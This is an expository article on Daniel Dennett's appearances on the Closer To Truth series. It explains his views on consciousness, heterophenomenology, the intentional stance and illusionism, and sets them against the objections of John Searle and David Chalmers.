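# Daniel Dennett on Closer To Truth: consciousness, functionalism and machine minds

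## Dennett's appearances on the series and the questions put to him

Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) was an American philosopher who worked on the mind, evolution and free will and spent most of his career at Tufts University. He argued that consciousness is real but is not what people take it to be, that scientists can study it from the outside, and that a machine with the right organization could have a mind. He explained these views many times to Robert Lawrence Kuhn, the creator and host of Closer To Truth, an American public television series on science and philosophy. Kuhn also interviewed two of Dennett's main opponents. John Searle, of the University of California, Berkeley, held that consciousness is a biological process and that running a computer program is not enough to produce a mind. David Chalmers, of New York University, holds that an account of what the brain does will not explain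 why we feel anything.

Dennett's training is relevant to his later views. According to Closer To Truth's *Daniel Dennett*, he studied with the logician W. V. Quine at Harvard, where he earned his first degree in 1963, and completed his doctorate at Oxford in 1965 under Gilbert Ryle, who had become known for attacking the idea of the mind as a ghost inside a machine.

### The series and its host

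Kuhn recorded the first season in 1999, and public stations began broadcasting it in 2000. More than 500 scientists, philosophers and other thinkers have since appeared in over 5,000 videos and 350 television episodes, according to Closer To Truth's *Meet the Team*. The not-for-profit organization behind the programme, also called Closer To Truth, reports that more than 200 stations carry the weekly half-hour show. Roughly a third of the material concerns consciousness and the brain, according to Kuhn's *A landscape of consciousness* (2024), a very long survey of theories that draws on the interviews.

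Kuhn trained in brain research, not philosophy. For his doctorate at the University of California, Los Angeles, he studied how the cortex responds electrically to signals from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. He later became an investment banker and an adviser to the Chinese government. In an interview with Searle that Closer To Truth has published in full, he says he went into the laboratory because he had wondered since before his teens how his mind was related to his brain, and when he took philosophy the number of rival solutions overwhelmed him.

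The early programmes were roundtables, with several guests arguing in one studio. Since a relaunch in 2008, Kuhn has interviewed guests one at a time, often in different cities and years, and built each episode by cutting together several guests' answers to a single question. "Why is Consciousness So Mysterious?" has seven guests and runs for under 27 minutes, so each gets less than four minutes on average, even before accounting for Kuhn's narration. The separate interviews, which the website groups by question into "topic series", are somewhat longer. One group, on what persons are, has nine videos that last about 72 minutes in total.

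In eight minutes, Dennett can state a position and answer an objection or two, but he rarely has time to argue for the position. His books and papers supply the missing steps.

### The record of Dennett's appearances

Dennett died on April 19, 2024. Three days later, Kuhn (2024), in *A Tribute to Daniel C. Dennett*, counted 19 web videos and 12 television episodes featuring him. The two counts probably overlap, since episodes are made from interviews. Kuhn also listed four "Chats", later conversations with one guest at a time. Three date from 2021, one on free will and moral responsibility, one on the philosophy of biology and how causes work in evolution, and one on consciousness and "virtual immortality". The fourth, from 2023, was about the mysteries of the mind and Dennett's memoir *I've Been Thinking*.

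The conversation most relevant to consciousness and machines is about virtual immortality, the idea that a person could survive death as a copy of their mind running on a computer. *Dennett on consciousness and other stuff* (2021), a viewer's account on the blog Why Evolution Is True, describes a 36-minute conversation that opens with panpsychism, the view that everything in the universe has some form of consciousness. Dennett dismissed it as no theory at all. Kuhn then asked why he called consciousness an illusion, and the rest of the talk dealt with artificial intelligence and whether one could back up a mind overnight. The blogger, who admired Dennett, found the answer about illusion too quick to follow fully. Other interviews in the series may also treat this claim too quickly, though it is the one that most needs careful explanation.

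The 2023 Chat, *Daniel Dennett on the Mysteries of the Mind*, covers a wider range of subjects, which Closer To Truth lists as language, evolution, logic, religion, free will, consciousness and artificial intelligence. Dennett had become famous outside philosophy as one of the "four horsemen" of the New Atheism, but he told Kuhn that religion was not among his favourite topics. He preferred to talk about life and mind.

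Dennett appears in at least two television episodes on consciousness. The first, "Why is Consciousness So Mysterious?" (season 1, episode 3, counting from the relaunch), also features Searle, Chalmers, the philosopher Colin McGinn and the psychologist Susan Blackmore. Searle and Chalmers appear with him again in "Toward a Science of Consciousness?" (season 14, episode 9). He was also a guest in "Is Free Will an Illusion?" (season 11) and "What Is Philosophy of Science?" (season 16). He is not on the guest list of "Is Consciousness an Illusion?" (season 10, episode 2), although no living philosopher was more closely tied to the question. Kuhn put it to six other people, including Galen Strawson, a fierce critic of the idea that consciousness is an illusion.

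In the season 1 episode, Kuhn asks how mindless particles in the brain can "experience" a sunset or Mozart's *Requiem*. In season 14, according to Closer To Truth's summary, he asks why seeing and hearing "feel like something" inside. Both questions are about where a familiar kind of inner feeling comes from, and both assume that it exists. Dennett usually began by asking what people are really reporting when they say they have this feeling.

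### How Kuhn set the three against each other

| Programme | Format | Dennett | Searle | Chalmers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do Brains Make Minds?" (recorded 1999) | Roundtable | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Why is Consciousness So Mysterious?" (season 1) | Interviews | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Toward a Science of Consciousness?" (season 14) | Interviews | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Can Brain Alone Explain Consciousness?" (season 16) | Interviews over 15 years | No | Yes | Yes |

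Kuhn filmed Searle and Chalmers together, with three other guests, for "Do Brains Make Minds?" in Irvine, California, in February 1999. Chalmers includes the recording in his list of *conversations, debates, and panels*. Kuhn spoke to both men again in 2007, some months apart, and in 2014 at a consciousness conference in Tucson, Arizona. He made the season 16 episode from these three encounters and calls it one of his favourites.

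Searle and Chalmers are an odd pairing for the question in the title, because both reject Dennett's view that a complete account from the outside would leave nothing out, and nobody in the episode defends it. They do disagree with each other, since Searle thought that the brain causes consciousness, while Chalmers thinks that something must be added to the physical story.

Dennett debated Chalmers in March 2019 at Pioneer Works, an arts centre in New York, but the event was not for Kuhn. They discussed whether superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is possible.

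The series comes closest to a confrontation between Dennett and Searle in its interviews on "What is the Mind-Body Problem?". Kuhn spoke to each man separately and raised the objections himself. In the Dennett interview, published by Closer To Truth, he puts it to Dennett that one could study consciousness from the outside for all eternity and still be "missing the fundamental core" of it, because the core is what it is like for the person who has it. Dennett laughs and calls this "an excellent John Searle imitation". He answers that people can keep looking inward as long as they treat their own reports as cautiously as they would anyone else's. This idea is central to heterophenomenology, his method of treating what people say about their experience as evidence of what they believe. Kuhn restates the answer, Dennett agrees with the restatement, and they move on.

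Kuhn asked Searle what about consciousness drives some philosophers to find it everywhere and others to eliminate it. Searle called the claim that consciousness is an illusion "crazy". He did not name Dennett, who probably never held the position Searle was attacking, that consciousness does not exist.

### The mind-body problem

When Kuhn asks him what the problem is, Dennett starts with behaviour. If mountains fought off the bulldozers that came to cut roads into them, he says, we would have a mind-mountain problem, and if plants did much more than catch the occasional insect, we would have a mind-plant problem. Animals, and people above all, have bodies that act in resourceful and clever ways, and we want to know how that works.

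Each of us already seems to know how the mind works in our own case. I know what I am doing and why, I know that I can see and hear, and when I decide to reach for an apple, I reach for it. We naturally suppose that other people have minds too. But if we open a skull, we find a brain, which does not look like what anyone expected a mind to look like. So the two puzzles are how the mind I know so well from the inside can govern my body, and whether you have one as well.

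In his survey, Kuhn instead asks how the felt experiences in our minds relate to the neural processes in our brains, which makes feeling the thing to explain from the start. Dennett's version has behaviour to explain, plus the fact that we *seem* to know our own minds perfectly. Someone who accepts Dennett's wording can hope to finish the job by explaining what people do and why they are so sure about their inner lives, but someone who accepts Kuhn's will think that the main thing, felt experience, is still unexplained.

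The oldest solution is dualism, the view that mind and body are different in kind and that both are real. Dennett traces it to René Descartes, who held that animals are elaborate clockwork and that only humans have an immaterial mind attached. Antoine Arnauld, one of his critics, asked whether light bouncing off a wolf into the eye of a sheep could really make the sheep flee by mechanism alone. Descartes said it could, but he thought no mechanism could hold an intelligent conversation, since there is no end to the sentences a person can understand. Dennett thinks this was a reasonable conclusion for someone who knew the machines of the seventeenth century, but he tells Kuhn that "all bets are off" now that we can take seriously a machine with a trillion moving parts.

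In his own interview, Searle distinguishes substance dualists, who believe in two kinds of thing, souls and bodies, from property dualists, who believe in one kind of thing with both physical and mental properties. He thinks many philosophers retreat to property dualism because they find substance dualism embarrassing.

Materialism, which philosophers often call physicalism, is the view that the mind is wholly physical. Kuhn cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and Chalmers, in which a narrow majority, 51.9 percent, favoured physicalism and 32.1 percent rejected it.

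Functionalism is a theory of what mental states are, and Searle explains it well, although he thinks it is false. It grew out of the failure of behaviourism, which held that having a mind is just behaving in certain ways. Searle says nobody can believe that about himself, because when he pinches himself he has a feeling as well as a reaction. Functionalists, he says, think of the mind as "a set of causal mechanisms that enables the body to function". A stimulus triggers an inner mechanism, which produces behaviour. The philosopher Ned Block, whom Kuhn quotes in the survey, adds that mental states are also defined by their relations to one another. He compares a mental state to a carburettor, which is anything that mixes fuel and air in an engine. On this view, pain is whatever state is caused by injury and in turn causes wincing, distress and a wish for it to stop.

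If that is right, the definition of pain doesn't depend on the material. A state with the same causes, effects and links to other states as pain would be pain, whether it occurred in a brain or a computer. Searle accepts that this follows from functionalism and thinks his Chinese room argument can refute the computer version.

Phenomenal consciousness is the felt side of experience, what it is like to see red or to be in pain. Block distinguishes it from access consciousness, which is information being available for use in thinking and speaking. Qualia are the individual felt qualities, such as the redness of red. Chalmers calls them "the raw sensations of experience" and gives Kuhn the examples of a red rose, the sound of a clarinet and the smell of mothballs. He says a complete map of his brain would not tell someone who had never smelled mothballs what they smell like. Dennett denied that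 qualia in this sense exist.

### Where Kuhn stands

Kuhn's survey arranges theories of consciousness in ten categories, roughly from the most physical to the least. He lets each theory's defenders make the case for it and does not choose among them. Dennett appears twice under materialism. The entry "Eliminative Materialism/Illusionism" groups him with Paul and Patricia Churchland and Keith Frankish, and Kuhn remarks there that critics often caricature their views. The second entry, under neurobiological theories, covers the multiple drafts model, Dennett's account of how the brain produces the contents of consciousness without any central place where they come together. Functionalism has a separate entry because Kuhn regards it as a principle that many theories share rather than a theory of consciousness. Kuhn also puts Searle's view under materialism, though Searle rejected that label.

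Kuhn calls Dennett's package of claims "admirably coherent" but adds that "buying it is a tall order". In the tribute, he says he might disagree with Dennett's conclusions about consciousness but would rather talk to him than to almost anyone, including people whose conclusions he might share. Kuhn (2024) is more specific in *A Landscape of Consciousness*, a later essay about the survey, where he describes his own hunch as a "Dualism-Idealism mashup", idealism being the view that only the mental is fundamental. "I can describe; I dare not defend," he writes. He might rank some form of quantum theory of consciousness second, which surprised him, and he "counterintuitively" puts a version of illusionism third.

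## How Dennett explains consciousness

Dennett reaches illusionism, which Kuhn puts third on his own list, at the end of his reasoning. He starts with evidence, because he thinks people have to settle what the facts are before they can explain consciousness, and much of his theory follows from how he settles them.

### What counts as data

In the mind-body interview on Closer To Truth, Dennett proposes to begin with a catalogue of everything that needs explaining. He follows the example of William Gilbert, the Elizabethan physician who studied magnets. Gilbert had little idea what a magnet was, but he made a good list of what magnets did. Such a catalogue is a phenomenology, in the original sense of the word. People usually catalogue the mind by introspection. Dennett wants an investigator to catalogue someone else's mind, so he calls his method heterophenomenology, "hetero" meaning other.

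The investigator records what the subject does and what happens in their brain and body, then asks them what they see, hear and feel. To learn anything from the recorded sounds, the investigator has to treat them as speech, and so as expressions of what the subject believes, rather than as noise like the squeak of a door. People lie, and they tend to give experimenters the answers they think experimenters want, so it helps to hide the aim of the study and give subjects a reason to make an honest effort, such as the 15 dollars an hour Dennett suggests.

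Critics object to the next step, in which the investigator counts the subject's beliefs as data without assuming that they are true. If a woman says that a red stripe is hovering in front of her, the investigator has to explain why she believes this but does not have to find a red stripe. In *Who's on First?*, Dennett (2003) calls the method a conservative extension of ordinary science and says it covers all of human consciousness without giving up the rules of experiment.

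Dennett also tells Kuhn that he has challenged his opponents to name a phenomenon or method that they accept but heterophenomenology leaves out. Someone who keeps a private diary of their inner life, for example, would have to compare it with other people's to find out how good it is, and would then be doing heterophenomenology. Searle and Chalmers think the method leaves out experience itself.

Dennett gives the example of a person who believes wholeheartedly that their visual field is detailed all the way to the edges. He says this person is "just wrong", and that scientists should explain the conviction rather than the detail, which does not exist.

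### A test at the edge of vision

Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020), in *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, tested a similar conviction about colour. They gave 160 people virtual-reality headsets that tracked their eyes, and let them look around filmed scenes such as a symphony rehearsal. The first four scenes were normal and lasted 20 seconds each. In the fifth, the colour began to fade after seven seconds everywhere except in a circle around wherever the person was looking. For the last eight seconds, everything outside the circle was grey. The experimenters then asked a series of questions, beginning with whether anything had seemed strange and ending with whether the colours had changed.

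The experimenters tested four sizes of circle, with 40 people for each. When the circle had a radius of 32.5 degrees, 83 percent of people noticed nothing, compared with 65 percent at 25 degrees and 50 percent at 17.5 degrees. At 10 degrees, when less than 5 percent of the visual field had any colour, 30 percent still missed the change. Afterwards the experimenters showed everyone what had happened, and they all saw the grey easily and were astonished to have missed it.

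This supports Dennett on the point that matters most to him, which is that believing we see a fully coloured scene is poor evidence that the colour is there. Many people kept believing it after most of the colour had gone. The result does not show that we see no colour at the edges of our vision, and 70 percent of people noticed the missing colour in the most extreme condition. Dennett (2018), in *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, lists "the absence of peripheral colour vision" among the discoveries that surprised people. That phrase is too strong because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, the outer retina has plenty of colour-sensitive cells, and people see colour there nearly as well as at the centre if the coloured patch is large enough. They attribute the result mainly to attention.

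They also concede that they cannot strictly rule out that people saw the grey but forgot it or could not report it, though they think this unlikely. *An embarrassment of richnesses*, a paper on the brain basis of visual experience, argues that failing to notice something does not entail failing to experience it. Attention too narrow to catch the missing colour may also be too narrow to catch a change in one's own experience. Dennett and Cohen had already rejected this kind of defence in a joint 2011 paper, arguing that no experiment could ever detect an experience cut off from everything a person can do or say.

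A small follow-up bears on where the conviction comes from. Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*, had people study several scenes and then turn their heads towards a view that was grey except at the centre. Those who had just seen the neighbouring part of the scene noticed the missing colour 33 percent of the time, and those who had seen a blank grey image never did. With six people in each group, the evidence is very weak, but it fits the idea that we use memory to predict colours.

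### The intentional stance

Dennett held that one needs a theory of intentionality before a theory of consciousness, a remark that Madigan put to him in an interview in *Minds and Machines*. Intentionality is the way thoughts and words are about things. Heterophenomenology already depends on it, since the investigator must treat the subject's noises as statements about something. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance, which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. In his 1971 paper "Intentional Systems", he used a chess computer to compare this stance with two other ways of making predictions.

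Suppose you want to predict the computer's next move. From the *physical stance*, you work it out from the state of the circuits and the laws of physics. This would work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation in time. From the *design stance*, you ignore the physics, read the program and assume that the machine works as its designers intended. This is much quicker, but it fails if a chip has burned out. From the *intentional stance*, you assume that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and you look for its best move. You don't need to know the program. This is the only practical way to play against a strong program.

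*Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) stresses that the choice between the stances is pragmatic. If we can usefully predict a thing by assuming that it will behave rationally, it is an intentional system, whether or not it "really" has beliefs. This is why Dennett tells Kuhn that the stance is neutral. An experimenter treats the subject as a person to get the data, and could do the same if the subject turned out to be a robot.

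He then seems to take some of this back. He says you can find out whether you are talking to a computer by pushing the intentional stance as far as it will go and seeing whether the thing breaks down, which would expose it as having no beliefs and desires. But if talk of beliefs were only a convenience, there would be no real lack of beliefs for the test to expose.

### Whether beliefs are real

For a time Dennett called his view instrumentalism, which treats a theory as a tool that need not describe anything real. Stich reports in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism* that Dennett later thought the word had been "a tactical error" and said he had always been a realist of a sort. He was not a realist like the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who thought a belief was a sentence-like item stored in the brain.

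Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, defends a position in between, which he calls "mild realism". In a passage that the blog New Savanna (2015) quotes, he points out that we could not predict one another unless there were some order in the world to exploit. He explains this order in terms of compression, an idea he described to the physicist Sean Carroll in the podcast *Daniel Dennett on Minds, Patterns, and the Scientific Image* (2020). To describe a picture of random confetti, you have to list every dot, but you can describe a chessboard briefly. A pattern exists where some description is shorter than the full list and lets you guess the next part better than chance. Dennett's test for whether the pattern is real is "can you make money betting on it?"

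The 1991 paper illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Certain groups of five cells, known as gliders, move diagonally across the grid. The rules apply only to single cells, but a person who tracks the gliders can predict at a glance what would otherwise take a long calculation. Dennett thinks that gliders are real for this reason, and that beliefs are real in the same way.

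He gave Carroll a human example too. A Martian who can track every particle is in a house when the telephone rings. The woman who answers says, "Yes dear, you're bringing the boss home for dinner?" and asks for a bottle of wine. She and the Martian both predict that two people will come through the door within half an hour with a bottle. The Martian had to compute the whole trip, down to every stop sign, so her prediction looks like a miracle to him. She made it by understanding what her husband wanted and intended. The Martian knows all the physics but has missed a pattern that is there for anyone to use.

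This makes having beliefs a matter of degree. Even a thermostat has something like a desire to keep the room warm, because we can predict its behavior by assuming it has that desire, though we could predict very little else about it. Fodor would say that this account explains why talking about beliefs works but not what a belief is, while Dennett thinks there is no further fact to find.

### The Cartesian theatre

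If a person's beliefs about their experience are the data, a theory has to explain how the brain produces them. Dennett thinks most people, including scientists, start from the wrong picture. In a 2004 interview for *Thought and Experience*, Dennett told Frankish that materialists had rejected only half of Descartes's view. They gave up the immaterial mind but kept the idea of a special place, now inside the brain, where things become conscious. Dennett calls this place the Cartesian theatre. It implies an audience, a little person or "homunculus" who watches the show.

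Dennett has two objections to the idea that a homunculus watches a show in the brain. We would still have to explain how the homunculus was conscious, and when scientists look in the brain, they don't find one. He grants that they might have. In the film *Men in Black*, a corpse's face swings open to reveal a tiny green man sitting at the controls, and nothing in the scene is contradictory.

The theatre would also need something to show. In *Why and How Does Consciousness Seem the Way it Seems?*, Dennett (2015) explains that cells in the retina turn light into trains of electrical pulses, which are not coloured. He says that nothing later turns the pulses back into colour, though many people assume that this happens in a private medium where we enjoy it. If there were such a second conversion, a third would have to turn the colour back into pulses before we could act on what we saw.

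He compares people who insist on the inner medium with Stone Age hunters who see a film on a DVD player. The hunters might conclude that the disc must contain tiny colours and sounds, or else magic, but it contains only a code. A DVD player turns the code back into colour because people are going to watch the screen. But a military drone could have a safety device that looks for red crosses, so that it will not fire on ambulances. The device could detect a cross in the digits from the drone's camera without displaying the picture to anyone. Dennett argues that pulses in the cortex can similarly lead a woman to judge and say that she sees a red stripe when nothing red or striped exists inside her or in front of her.

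Dennett proposes that the stripe seems to be there because the brain constantly predicts its own reactions as well as events outside it. For example, when we see a baby, we expect to feel an urge to cuddle it, we feel the urge, and we take cuteness to be a property we have detected in the baby. He thinks something similar is true of colours and sweetness. Our reactions, and our expectations of them, make a quality seem to be there, although we mistakenly feel that the quality causes our reaction. The paper offers this as a proposal and illustrates it with familiar experiences, not experiments.

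### Fame in the brain

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett replaced the theatre with the multiple drafts model. Many processes in the brain simultaneously interpret what the senses deliver, and their results circulate like drafts of an essay, with no final version that counts as the conscious one. He later decided that the metaphor wasn't vivid enough and began to speak of "fame in the brain", thinking of Andy Warhol's remark that everyone would be famous for fifteen minutes.

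Dennett told Frankish that consciousness is "more like fame than television". Being on television is all-or-nothing, whereas fame consists in what other people go on to do because of you. In his account, contents in the brain compete for influence, and the winners leave traces in memory, affect what we think of next and set off further chains of events. Having this influence is all there is to their being conscious, and no extra quality is added afterwards.

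On Dennett's account, there need be no exact moment when something becomes conscious. When Shevlin asked about this in *Interview with Daniel Dennett* (2019), Dennett described a reader absorbed in a book while a clock strikes. At the third chime, she realises that it is the third. She was not aware of the first two when they sounded, but she is now conscious of having heard them. Dennett compares this with the origin of a species, a real event that nobody can date to the year or even the century.

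His model has much in common with the global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Dennett (2001) endorsed the version proposed by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache. But he told Shevlin that Dehaene's word "ignition" was dangerous because it suggests a sudden leap into consciousness, which would bring back the line Dennett wanted to remove.

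### The user illusion

People get what they want from a smartphone by touching a few icons on its screen, without any idea of what is going on inside. Engineers call this simplified display a user illusion. Dennett told Shevlin that evolution has done something similar for us, and that we are "the beneficiary of an illusion", not its victim. He also insisted that the apps are real and do what they appear to do, but that our access to the workings behind them is very simplified.

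A phone, however, has a user outside it, and Dennett has already ruled out a user inside the head. He says the first users are other people. When two people talk, each sees the other as a conscious agent, a simplified picture that leaves out nearly everything in the other's brain. Each can then apply the same technique to themselves, by asking themselves questions and noticing their answers. On this view, we learn to think of ourselves as conscious partly because others need to know what we are up to.

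Dennett thinks that the main purpose of all this is self-control. The pilot of a hot-air balloon can control only whether it goes up or down. Human beings can think about almost anything and respond to each thought in countless ways, so they need a way to manage the possibilities. He asks readers to imagine putting a plastic wastebasket over their head and climbing a rope. People can imagine this at once, but he writes "Maybe, but maybe not" about whether a chimpanzee that knows both objects well could do the same.

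Dennett compares the self to the "virtual governor" of a group of linked electrical generators. Together the generators keep a steadier frequency than any of them could alone, and engineers speak of a virtual governor although no such device exists. In the same way, he thinks, we have no inner pilot. Culture, as well as genes, plays a large part in forming the self. He told Frankish that growing up among people who talk installs habits of thought in the brain, much as one installs an operating system, and that without these habits we would have no stream of consciousness of the human kind. Animals feel pain and pleasure, but he doubts that they can dwell on things as we do.

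Two viewers' accounts of the 2021 Chat suggest he told Kuhn much the same. According to the biologist Jerry Coyne, who writes the blog Why Evolution Is True, Dennett said the illusion arises from many neurons that together make it seem as if there is a single decider, and that this arrangement evolved to give us self-control. Psybertron's *Under No Illusion* (2022), an admirer's notes mixing Dennett's answers with the writer's own comments, also gives self-control as the main function. According to the notes, consciousness is real, and the illusion is that a first person inside is having the experience.

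Dennett never had direct evidence that consciousness evolved for this purpose. A computer can imitate another machine without having its physical parts, but brains are built very differently from computers, and Dennett calls the idea that they do something similar "a very promising hunch".

### How far he was an illusionist

Dennett complains that people reduce his theory to the claim that consciousness is an illusion, ask whose illusion it could be, and dismiss it. He denies that there is an inner witness or a place where experience happens. He also denies qualia, which Closer To Truth's *Dennett’s Illusionism* quotes him describing in 1988 as properties of experience that are "intrinsic, ineffable, private, and immediately apprehensible". But he affirms that we are conscious, that we see colours and feel pain, and that things seem to us a certain way. He told Carroll that his motto is "X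 is real but it's not what you think it is", and he applied it to free will as well.

Dennett was willing to call this view illusionism. In 2016 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published a set of papers on illusionism, led by one from Frankish. Dennett's contribution, titled "Illusionism as the Obvious Default Theory of Consciousness", compares consciousness to stage magic. People who see a magician saw a woman in half look for the trick before they consider revising physics. He thinks researchers should likewise first try to explain how the brain produces the appearance, and turn to something more exotic only if they fail. In *Not Disillusioned*, his reply to the contributors, Frankish puts Dennett first among the advocates of illusionism.

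Many philosophers call Dennett an eliminativist. He resisted the label, and told Carroll that he had spent decades fighting the idea that everyday things are unreal because physics does not mention them. Whether the label fits depends partly on what one means by qualia. If the word refers only to the fact that coffee tastes different from tea, Dennett eliminates nothing. But he does deny that the taste is a private inner quality over and above everything it leads us to believe and do, and people who think it is such a quality will say he has eliminated what needs explaining.

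### Panpsychism

According to Coyne's summary on Why Evolution Is True, Dennett called panpsychism "regressive and unfortunate" and "almost embarrassing" in the 2021 Chat. He attributed its popularity to young philosophers who need a radical thesis to get noticed. That claim about motives is no argument against the view, but he also argued that panpsychism explains nothing and amounts to "a labored definition of mentality or consciousness". Saying that an electron has a little experience does not help us predict anything about electrons or explain why people have the experiences they do.

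The British philosopher Philip Goff, a panpsychist, thinks this gets the evidence wrong. In *Philip Goff*, just before Fridman asked him to compare his position with Dennett's, Goff said that the reality of feelings is a datum "over and above the data of public observation". If he is right, accounting for that datum can justify a theory even if the theory predicts nothing new about behaviour. Dennett would treat Goff's certainty, like everyone else's, as a belief to explain.

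## Whether his account leaves experience out: Searle and Chalmers

Searle and Chalmers side with Goff on this. They say a theory must explain feelings themselves as well as what people believe about their feelings. They think Dennett has explained, at most, how the brain handles information and why people talk as they do about their inner lives. But they have different reasons, and Dennett answered them differently.

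### Searle's two kinds of reduction

In *The Mystery of Consciousness*, Searle (1995) began his review of Dennett's *Consciousness Explained* by asking readers to pinch the skin of their left forearm. The pinch sends signals up the spine to the cortex, and a few hundred milliseconds later it hurts. The person also gains a disposition to say "yes" if asked whether they felt something. For Searle, the pain is the hurting, which is caused by the signals and causes the disposition.

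Searle reads Dennett as leaving out the feeling of pain. On this reading, only "discriminative states" come between the signals and the disposition. These states make the body respond differently to different pressures, and a machine that detects pressure has the same kind of states. Searle objects that Dennett "denies the existence of the data".

Searle called his view biological naturalism, and he explained it to Kuhn in a Closer To Truth interview on whether a person can be a soul. He held that brain processes cause all our conscious states, and that those states occur in the brain as part of its biology. Consciousness is therefore, in his view, *causally reducible*, meaning that a complete account of the brain would explain how every conscious state comes about and how it works. But it is not *ontologically reducible*, meaning that it is not just the processes an outside observer could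 describe.

Heat is reducible in both ways. The motion of molecules explains everything heat does, and physicists went on to say that heat is that motion, setting aside the feeling of warmth. Searle thinks we cannot take the second step with pain, because how it feels is what we wanted to explain. Unlike a nerve pathway, a pain exists only when someone feels it.

Kuhn suggested to Searle that even a thousand more years of physics and biology would leave something out. Searle disagreed. He said a perfect science of the brain would leave nothing out, because it would explain exactly how light striking the eye leads to an experience of pink. But a description of the nerve cells alone would not describe the experience. So Searle thinks science can explain experience, and he accuses Dennett of taking it off the list of things to explain.

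### Why Searle rejects the soul

Kuhn pointed out that believers in the soul would welcome Searle's position. They would say that if no outside description captures consciousness, there must be something beyond the physical world. Searle blamed philosophers' habit, since Descartes, of using "mental" and "physical" as if nothing could be both. He wanted to drop the words and ask how the brain works. He had never seen a solid argument for a soul, and he said that a soul that moved the body would have to put energy into the brain from outside, which would violate the conservation of energy. When Kuhn replied that someone who already assumes a spiritual world will not mind this, Searle admitted that he could only show them what else their view would commit them to. Dennett uses the same argument about energy in *Consciousness Explained*, so his dispute with Searle was not about the supernatural.

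Searle also rejected property dualism. If mental properties are outside the physical world, and physical events have only physical causes, then mental properties have no effect on anything, a view philosophers call epiphenomenalism. In his mind-body interview with Closer To Truth, Searle said this would mean that nobody in history ever drank because he was thirsty, which he could not imagine believing. Critics have often called him a property dualist anyway, because a feeling that no outside description can capture sounds a lot like a non-physical property. He always denied it, but his distinction between the two reductions does not make clear how his view differs from property dualism.

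### Whether consciousness could be an illusion

Searle gave Kuhn a one-line argument against calling consciousness an illusion: "if I have the illusion that I'm conscious, then I am conscious." In the 1995 review, he explains it with a sunset. Astronomers can accept that the sun appears to sink while denying that it really does, because the earth's rotation explains the appearance. With consciousness, Searle says, the appearance is the reality in question, so we cannot accept one and deny the other. He does not claim that people are always right about their experiences. Someone with a phantom limb is wrong about where the pain is but is still in pain.

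Dennett's first answer is that introspection needs the same checks as any other testimony, which is how he replied to Kuhn's "John Searle imitation" on Closer To Truth. He allowed that our convictions about our own minds may "almost always" be true, but said that an investigator must not assume so.

Dennett's second answer concerns the word "seem". Searle assumes that when someone seems to be in pain, there is a felt appearance, and the person then forms a belief about it. In *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett denies that there are two steps. He argues that seeming to have a feeling with a special inner quality is judging that one has it, and that judgment can be false. If he is right, an illusion of qualia is a false belief that one has qualia, and a person can hold that belief without having any.

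Dennett and Searle argued about this in the letters pages of The New York Review of Books in December 1995. Dennett wrote that consciousness would remain a mystery until someone found a "dead obvious intuition" about it and showed that the intuition was false. His candidate was the belief that we know what we are talking about when we speak of the feeling of pain as an inner quality that the stimulus causes and that in turn causes the reaction. "How could anyone deny that!?" he wrote. "Just watch." Searle took this as a confession that Dennett denied feelings altogether. Dennett partly invited the misreading, because he switched from "the feeling of pain" to "the quale" within a sentence and meant to deny only the second.

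In his reply, Searle restated his argument as "If it consciously seems to me that I am conscious, then I am conscious." This is true, but only because the word "consciously" already contains the conclusion. Without that word, the sentence would be about seeming in general, and Dennett could say that seeming is a kind of belief. The argument therefore doesn't refute him.

Dennett has not shown that seeming is only belief, either. He has good evidence that people make mistakes about their experience, such as the conviction that we see colour all the way to the edges. But those are mistakes about what an experience is like or how much it contains. Concluding that nobody has ever had an experience with a felt quality takes a further argument. With pain, it is very hard to believe that the hurting is a judgment. Searle asked whether readers who pinched themselves were "postulating special inner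 qualities", in Dennett's phrase, and most would probably say that they just felt a pinch.

Searle thought Dennett had confused two meanings of "objective". The claim that Van Gogh died in France is objective in the first sense because it is true whatever anyone's opinion is, while the claim that he was a better painter than Renoir depends on taste. Mountains are objective in the second sense because they exist whether or not anyone experiences them, but pains are not. Searle argued that science has to be objective in the first sense, and that it can find objective truths about things that exist only when someone feels them, such as the fact that many people have back pain.

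This is a good reply to anyone who argues that scientists cannot recognise feelings because they observe from outside. Dennett answered that working scientists already use his method, including the biologists Francis Crick and Gerald Edelman, whom Searle had praised. Searle replied that he had checked with both, and that neither denied that conscious experience exists. The practice of science can't settle the matter, because a neurologist who asks a patient where it hurts and writes down the answer is doing what both philosophers recommend. Searle would treat the patient's answer as evidence of a pain, and Dennett would treat it as evidence of what the patient believes.

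### Chalmers's easy and hard problems

Chalmers made the phrase "the hard problem" famous with a talk in Tucson in 1994 and a paper the following year. He contrasts the hard problem with the easy problems, such as how the brain tells one stimulus from another, combines information, controls behaviour and reports on its own states. These may take a century or more to solve, but he calls them easy because we know what a solution would look like. Each concerns a function, and we explain a function by finding the mechanism that performs it.

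The hard problem is why any of this comes with experience. In *Hard Problem of Consciousness* (2016), Chalmers describes light entering his eyes, signals passing to the back of his brain and an action following. He says that from the outside he looks like a complicated mechanism, a robot. That description leaves out what it is like to be him. Explaining another function would add another part to the mechanism, so he thinks no number of such explanations can solve the problem.

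In the Closer To Truth interview *David Chalmers*, on the physics of consciousness, Kuhn asks about theories that identify consciousness with a quantum event. Chalmers thinks they do no better than the older claim that pain is the firing of certain nerve fibres. He argues that nobody is entitled to say consciousness *is* a physical process without first explaining consciousness in terms of that process.

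Chalmers proposes treating consciousness as fundamental, like space, time and mass, and looking for laws that connect it to the physical world. One speculative version uses integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how thoroughly a system combines information. In this version, a system that combines enough information becomes conscious, and its consciousness then "collapses" a quantum state, turning a range of possibilities into a definite outcome. Chalmers calls this "an updated version of Descartes". Searle would reject it, but it gives consciousness a physical effect and so avoids the epiphenomenalism that he could not believe.

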